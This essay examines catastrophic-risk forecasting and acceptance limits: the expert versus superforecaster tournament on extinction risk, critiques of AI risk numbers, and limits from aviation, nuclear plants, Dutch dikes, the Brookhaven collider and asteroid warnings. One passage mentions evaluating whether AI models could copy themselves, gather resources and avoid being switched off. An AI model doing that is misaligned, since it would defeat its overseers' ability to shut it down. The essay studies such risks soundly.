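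Of the tournament's 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away, such as foreign elections or the price of gold. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. The institute recruited the experts partly through its own contacts, so they are not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

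Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

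The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Because a payment in 2100 would not motivate participants, the organisers rewarded them on long-range questions for predicting what the others would say. They also asked for each person's own belief, without payment, and the headline results come mostly from those answers.

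The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For each human cause in the table, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
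| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The groups agreed about natural causes such as asteroids, where both could start from data, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. A general belief that the world is fragile or resilient may shape all of a person's answers.

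Four months of debate changed little. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. The fall in the experts' estimate is also hard to interpret, because about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

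*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that forecasters may have failed to converge because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of weighing it methodically. Such disagreement is especially likely to persist when no event will prove anyone wrong for decades. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

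The institute then tested whether longer discussion would help by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Their median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 30. They came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would arrive, which matters a great deal to an official deciding what to do this year.

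A survey of the public raised a more basic doubt about the numbers. Several hundred people gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell 600,000-fold, to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. Respondents may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody had yet tried the experiment on them.

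### Checking the forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

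Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend either.

Forecasters' accuracy on these near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it does not show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The organisers had hoped these results would show whether the worried or the unworried forecasters were more accurate, but Morris, writing with the institute, notes that the two groups had often made the same short-range predictions. The next large batch of questions is due to resolve in 2030.

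The results of a single tournament also go out of date. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a three-year panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its results suggest that the superforecasters have changed their minds about the pace of AI. In 2022 they expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. By June 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than the experts do.

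A later wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again included forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. It also included forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as losses from cybercrime and the date when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI, even though they consider it the best exercise of its kind. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions, but they think a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes the people affected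 an explanation. In their view, a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

A forecaster might estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a group of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

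A forecaster might instead use a tested model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but even if they got the date right, they would not know whether people could control that AI.

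The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a mathematical example to show how many questions it would take to detect exaggeration of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1% and so exaggerates every rarer danger. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their methods give different forecasts for only about one question in a hundred, and the difference there is slight, so chance affects their scores much more. If the floor is ε, the average difference in score is of the order of ε² under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed to tell the forecasters apart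 grows as 1/ε⁴. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million questions, or about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

Far fewer questions are needed if both forecasters answer the same ones, because luck then affects them alike. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%. No tournament on existential risk comes close to that, so the objection holds in practice. But researchers can study the exaggeration by asking about rare events whose frequency they already know, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, and Karger's team has begun to do so. Skill at judging these risks may not carry over to AI.

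Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worry about extinction draws people into forecasting. Karger points to selection in both directions. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, which would raise that group's median. The experts' median would be lower if the most worried experts stayed out, and they may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part.

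### The judgement inside the decision

Karger responds to critics of such numbers that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A legislator who holds a hearing on extinction from AI has already assumed that the risk is large enough to deserve one. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. If she had only called herself an optimist, most listeners would have imagined a far smaller number.

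The reply also applies to inaction. A minister who refuses to delay a powerful AI system because the danger is speculative has judged that the risk is too small to justify the delay. That judgement doesn't commit the minister to 0.3% or any other figure, only to a probability below the level that would justify the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgement when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader suggested also checking that those policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

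This reply shows that officials cannot avoid judging the risk, but not that a published median will improve their judgement. Readers may give a figure of 3% more weight than the guesses behind it deserve, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government needs better grounds than that for a costly restriction. Their argument is a much weaker reason for doing nothing, because the ignorance that undermines an estimate of 3% also undermines an estimate near zero.

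Another reader pointed out that a forecast of extinction from AI already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting alone would not remove. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody intervenes. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products. A low number may therefore mean either that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects strong safeguards.

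### Using an unreliable number

An official can still test a decision against the range of forecasts. Karger suggests working through the decision with 0.3% and then with 3%, roughly the superforecasters' and experts' figures for extinction from AI. If the same choice comes out best both times, the official does not have to decide which group to believe. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the true probability may lie outside the range. By contrast, when the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used, so readers could see that the answer rested on an unsettled question.

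Some kinds of error, such as a habit of exaggerating every small probability, would not change how risks are ranked. Both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, and natural causes far less likely than either. But for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%, with AI at about 2%. They also thought nuclear war about seven times likelier than an engineered disease to cause extinction, whereas Ord's estimates of existential risk are about thirty times higher for engineered diseases than for nuclear war. An official who wants a ranking has to choose the outcome first and then check whether different forecasters agree on the order.

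Forecasts can also help identify what to investigate next. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk. In the debate between the worried and the sceptical, one of the most informative questions was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They gave it only about a 1% chance, so to be consistent they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it did not appear. A government that paid for such evaluations would probably not settle the argument, but it would learn early if the sceptics had reason to change their minds.

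Morris proposes asking forecasters how likely a disaster is under each policy that a government is considering. Their answers would bear directly on the government's choice, though they would be no easier to verify. Forecasters whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still agree on which policy reduces the risk most.

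## Setting a limit on acceptable catastrophic risk

An analyst estimates a project's risk and compares it with an acceptance limit set in advance. If the estimate is below the limit, the project may go ahead. If it is above, engineers add safeguards and the analyst estimates the risk again. Most industries that have such limits use them this way, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

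The timing matters because a company that sees the risk estimate before setting a limit has an incentive to call the estimated risk acceptable. *Natural Hazard Risk Tolerance Literature Review* (2023), from New Zealand's public natural disaster insurer, Toka Tū Ake EQC, also recommends setting limits beforehand and attaching a response to each level of risk. An authority might remove an intolerable risk, reduce a tolerable one and monitor an acceptable one.

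Whoever sets a limit must decide which harms it covers, who could suffer them and over what period. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times as large as each old one but about as strict overall, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

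### Aircraft and nuclear plants

For airliners, the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure that would prevent a safe landing. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a former association of European regulators, explained the figure in *System Design and Analysis*. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faulty systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed "arbitrarily" that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

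The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses this figure. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps values that engineers first derived for Concorde, because aircraft that meet them have proved acceptably safe in service. Besides the calculation, a manufacturer seeking approval must show that no single failure would be catastrophic. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Airlines fly enough hours to show whether accidents from all systems combined stay near one in ten million hours, though nobody could confirm the figure for each separate failure.

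British nuclear regulators treat a plant as unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this middle rule vague. Koessler and colleagues trace the levels to a review of the risks that people accept in common activities such as driving. The upper limit is close to the American road death rate of one in 9,395 that Sandman quotes. Driving is an awkward comparison because drivers choose the risk and benefit from the journey, while people living near a reactor may have had no say.

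The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals relative to other dangers. Under the version it published in 1983, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face, and a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths expected among people within 50 miles. The commission consulted the public and justified its approach partly by comparing nuclear power with its main competitor, coal. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

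Many other regulators copied limits from each other, which helps explain why one in a million a year is so common for the risk to an individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted yearly probability ranges from one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had derived a limit by weighing costs against benefits.

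### The Dutch dike calculation

The Netherlands tried to derive a limit on acceptable flood risk after a storm on 1 February 1953 broke its dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The economic loss was about 10% of gross domestic product, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But statistical work before the Second World War had shown that higher floods are less likely but have no practical maximum, so no dike could be completely safe. The government's Delta Committee had to choose how much risk to accept, and asked mathematicians in Amsterdam for a method.

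Their answer, which van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, set out in full, was to make the combined cost of dikes and floods as small as possible. Suppose that engineers raise a dike by h metres, at a fixed cost plus k per metre. The yearly probability of a flood, p, starts at p₀ and falls as p₀·exp(−a·h), where a measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. A flood destroys property worth V, so the expected loss is p·V a year. At a discount rate d, which reduces the weight of later losses, all future losses together are worth p·V/d today. The total is therefore:

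total cost = fixed cost + k·h + p₀·exp(−a·h)·V/d

Raising the dike a little further costs k per metre and saves a·p·V/d per metre. While the saving is larger, building higher is worthwhile. The best height is where the two are equal, which gives the best flood probability:

p = k·d/(a·V)

This acceptance limit is an output of the calculation. It becomes stricter when there is more to lose and looser when dikes are expensive or the government gives less weight to the future.

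Van Dantzig put k at 42 million guilders per metre, a at 2.6, V at 10 billion guilders and d at 2% a year, all chosen to err on the side of safety. The formula then gives an annual flood probability of 0.000032, or about one flood in 31,000 years. On his most pessimistic estimate, the existing dikes would allow about one flood in 260 years. Each extra metre of height makes a flood about 13 times rarer, so reaching the lower probability would require raising the dikes by about 1.8 metres, which would increase the critical water level from 4.25 to about 6.1 metres.

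His fuller version allowed for the slow sinking of the dikes and doubled V to cover human lives and social disruption. This gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, but he thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once and considered roughly 6 metres safe enough. Such choices change the height fairly little. Doubling V halves the acceptable flood probability but adds only 27 centimetres to the dike.

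The Delta Committee's own figures for South Holland gave a stricter result, about one in 125,000 a year, according to *Optimization Example*, a page in a TU Delft textbook. Politicians then settled on one in 10,000. The table compares the calculations with the legal standards.

| Source | Event limited | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Van Dantzig's figures, simple formula | Flood | 1 in 31,000 |
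| Delta Committee's figures, South Holland | Flood | 1 in 125,000 |
| Law of 1996, densely populated west | Water above the design level | 1 in 10,000 |
| Law of 1996, upper Rhine and Meuse | Water above the design level | 1 in 1,250 |
| Standards since 2017 | Failure of a dike segment | Set segment by segment |

The older standards limited how often the water could exceed the level a dike was built for, and officials expected floods to be rarer than that. A later national study found that floods were more likely, because dikes can also fail through weaknesses in the soil. River dikes built for a water level with a one in 1,250 chance of being exceeded each year often had a yearly failure probability of around one in 100. This was part of the reason the government began to limit the probability of failure itself in 2017.

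Economists also found a fault in the formula. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. As the property behind a dike becomes more valuable, the same flood probability means a larger expected loss. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) therefore concluded that the government should keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range and let the acceptable flood probability fall over time. Dutch law still sets fixed probabilities. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) adapted van Dantzig's formula to include growth and rising water. The adapted formula agreed well with the calculations behind the 2017 standards for 73 dike segments. Those standards also account for the risk of death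 to individuals and groups.

Van Dantzig doubted that the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at a haphazardly chosen moment. He wrote that the factor for lives and disruption required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". He also questioned whether an average loss is a good guide when a country faces few comparable risks, and noted that losses would jump if a flood left too few resources to rebuild. Both concerns apply more strongly to a disaster that could kill everyone.

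### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit for such a disaster comes from the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

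Compton did give the interview, but the calculation he described was almost certainly never made. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares the story with the physicists' technical report and finds that the report contains no probability, nor any result from which one could be calculated. The report argues that a runaway reaction is unreasonable to expect, but acknowledges a "distant probability" that the process might be more complicated than its analysis allowed. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

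Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that the limit, at least, was Compton's real opinion. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a probability of three in a million implies an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Someone might defend that in a world war, but Compton seems to have chosen the limit privately, and Kent found no sign that its publication caused controversy.

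### The dispute over the Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, before it started operating, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet made by the collider might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against this convincing, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory alone.

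Similar collisions occur naturally when cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Moon. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have lasted 4.5 billion years. A group led by the physicist Wit Busza used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk. A second group, led by Arnon Dar, did the same using the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied each group's result by a world population of six billion to obtain expected deaths.

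| Bound | Highest probability over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza group, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent argues that someone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound. He thinks the government clearly would not have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He considers a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad, since most people prefer a known loss to a gamble with the same average loss. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called multiplying the probability by the number of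 deaths "absurd", although expected loss is a standard tool of risk analysis and van Dantzig's formula depends on it.

The physicists had also misread their own numbers. The Dar group wrote that its result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But its upper bound on the risk was two in a billion a year, which adds up to 100% over that period, so the result did not rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth. In the first version of its report, the Busza group gave a weaker bound of one in 10,000 and said this still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group tightened its calculations, withdrew the reassurance and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

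Kent derives a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which allows no more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about one in 10^15 a year. If people not yet born also count, and humanity might otherwise survive at its present size for a billion years, the loss is ten million times greater and the limit falls to one in 10^22 a year.

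The result depends on which industry's risk limit Kent starts from. Scaling the British limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths in the same way gives about two in 10^13 a year, and scaling the Swiss limit gives about two in 10^18. None of the bounds in the table meets even the looser limit, so his central criticism still holds. Kent admits that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but points out that this would be an argument for taking a risk, whereas the laboratory had told the public that the risk was negligible.

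Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an alternative called the asteroid test. Asteroids already pose a yearly extinction risk of perhaps one in a billion, so an experiment that adds less might seem acceptable. Kent replies that an existing danger does not justify adding another. Nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that everyone dies anyway and these deaths barely change the total. Governments may also be able to deflect an asteroid, which makes it a poor example of an unavoidable risk.

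Kent says theoretical physicists and administrators set the criteria for RHIC without involving risk specialists or representatives of the public. The US government authorised the experiment based partly on the original report, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the revision. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Kent was a party to the dispute, but readers can accept his proposal without taking his side. He wants a limit agreed well before any risky experiment, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in the result. Physicists' training helps them judge whether strangelets are likely, but gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear.

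### When the safety argument may be wrong

Experience cannot confirm that an experiment meets limits this low. An observer would need about three billion years without a disaster to exclude a yearly risk above one in a billion with 95% confidence. The Moon has survived that long, but Kent calculates that it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving if the danger were as high as the Busza group's bounds allow. Applying the Moon's record to a collider also requires a series of theoretical steps, any of which may be wrong.

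Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

A safety report estimates the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Suppose that this estimate is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Uncertainty about the argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate that is already almost zero can hardly fall.

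An error rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the Dar group's argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

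In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. Physicists had overlooked that no one would be around to observe the Earth's destruction, which makes its survival weaker evidence of safety than they had assumed. The corrected bound on the risk was still very low, at less than one in a trillion a year. An oversight by nuclear weapons designers had a much larger effect in the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

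The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit this, and they show how much it matters using the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist might answer that a flaw in a proof of safety is no evidence of danger, and put the figure far lower. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that a reported risk of one in a billion leaves out a much larger judgement about the risk if the safety argument is flawed.

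The chance of a flaw in the safety argument also makes Kent's limit very hard to meet. If that chance is one in a thousand, a limit of one in 10^15 would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below one in a trillion. No committee could demonstrate that with a single argument. Calculating a smaller probability of disaster does not help either. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the LHC's safety spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40, but the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater than that.

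Independent arguments help because the danger returns only if all of them fail. A later safety study of the LHC argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would keep their electric charge, and that even if they could lose that charge, the survival of dense stars shows they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. If three such arguments each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail in one case in a billion. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the chance that all three fail is higher. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other teams repeat the calculations and that a group of critics try to prove the experiment dangerous.

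One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that any action is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same worry arises whenever someone describes a large enough disaster, however unlikely, as in Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability worth acting on. It answers that Pascal's mugging is hardly a problem for advanced AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

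### Risk limits for AI

Forecasts of extinction from AI can be compared with the British nuclear limits because extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk that it happens. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which averages about one in 20,000 a year. That falls between the two British limits, where an operator must keep reducing the risk. The experts' 3% averages about one in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The comparison is rough, because the British limits apply to a single plant and the forecasts to all AI worldwide. It suggests that even an agreed limit would not settle what to do about AI while the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

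For this reason, Koessler and colleagues propose using limits indirectly. They call an acceptance limit a "risk threshold". Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. A company would first choose such limits. It would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. That level would become a capability threshold, which the company could test for directly.

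With a common limit, a company could set its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at about the same level of risk. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting such thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A company that does this might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realising it.

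The mapping is the difficult step because it relies on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. With the Dutch water levels, for example, officials enforced a measurable proxy for decades while the real risk was more than ten times higher than they believed. Companies would also have a motive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve.

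They also note a problem with marginal risk, the risk that an action adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others. They encourage companies to experiment with limits now, but regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set them.

Governments and companies have so far adopted the idea only in part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but left themselves free to define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define risk levels by what a model can do, and may also use risk estimates. Neither the Seoul commitments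 nor the code sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

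## Trigger levels for asteroid warnings

Astronomers who watch for dangerous asteroids have agreed on trigger levels for an asteroid's estimated size and chance of impact, much as AI companies later set capability thresholds for their models. They have never settled how much risk of an impact the world should accept. An asteroid called 2024 YR4 became the first real case for the trigger levels in January 2025.

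### From positions to a probability

Astronomers photograph an asteroid to record its position against the background stars at a given moment. Observatories send these positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. Three groups then calculate orbits separately: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Italy, and NEODyS, a private Italian service.

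Each group looks for the orbit that best fits all the positions. Because every position contains a small error, many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. In the simplest method, a computer draws thousands of these orbits at random, favouring those that fit best, and follows each one into the future. If 13 in every 1,000 strike Earth, the impact probability is 1.3%. This figure reflects only astronomers' uncertainty about the asteroid's path.

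On the day of a possible impact, the orbits that fit the observations place the asteroid somewhere along a thin strip of space. If the strip is 100 times as long as Earth is wide, Earth lies on it, and every spot is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 30 Earth-widths and Earth still lies inside, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. If later observations rule out the part that contains Earth, the chance falls almost to zero. If the asteroid is going to hit, the strip keeps shrinking around Earth until the chance reaches 100%.

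A rising probability is therefore a normal stage in ruling out an impact. If the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss. No more than ten of the 100 should go on to reach 10%, because about one in ten of those will hit, and only about one hit is expected among the whole 100.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to communicate asteroid risk to the public. It combines an asteroid's size and impact probability into a whole number from 0 to 10. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1. An asteroid able to cause local destruction reaches level 3 when its chance of impact is at least 1%, and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Apophis reached level 4 in 2004, with a peak probability of 2.7%. The asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1% but stayed at level 3 because it is less than a fifth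 as wide as Apophis.

*2024 YR4* (2026), a study of old images that may show the asteroid, calls the Torino scale "semi-arbitrary". Near a boundary between levels, a small difference in estimates can change an asteroid's rating. The three centres' first impact probabilities for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of each other, but the two centres in Italy rated it level 1 and CNEOS rated it level 0.

Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the ordinary danger from others of the same size or larger:

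Palermo value = log₁₀(P / (f·T))

P is the impact probability, f is how many such impacts happen in an average year, and T is the number of years until the possible impact. As an invented example, suppose such impacts happen once in 1,000 years and the possible impact is eight years away. The background chance, f·T, is then 0.8%. An asteroid with a 0.8% chance of impact scores 0, one with an 8% chance scores +1, and one with a 0.008% chance scores −2. Astronomers monitor objects that score between −2 and 0 and expect no consequences from those below −2. When 2024 YR4 scored above −2 soon after its discovery, the three centres checked one another's results before publishing them.

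### Who should act, and when

Neither scale specifies who should do what. Two groups took on that job after starting in 2014 on the recommendation of a United Nations (UN) committee. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and orbit specialists. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which ESA chairs, brings together space agencies. In October 2016 SMPAG drafted three trigger levels.

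| Action | Who acts | Probability | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | IAWN | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Begin planning preparations on the ground | Not named | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Begin planning options for space missions | SMPAG | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

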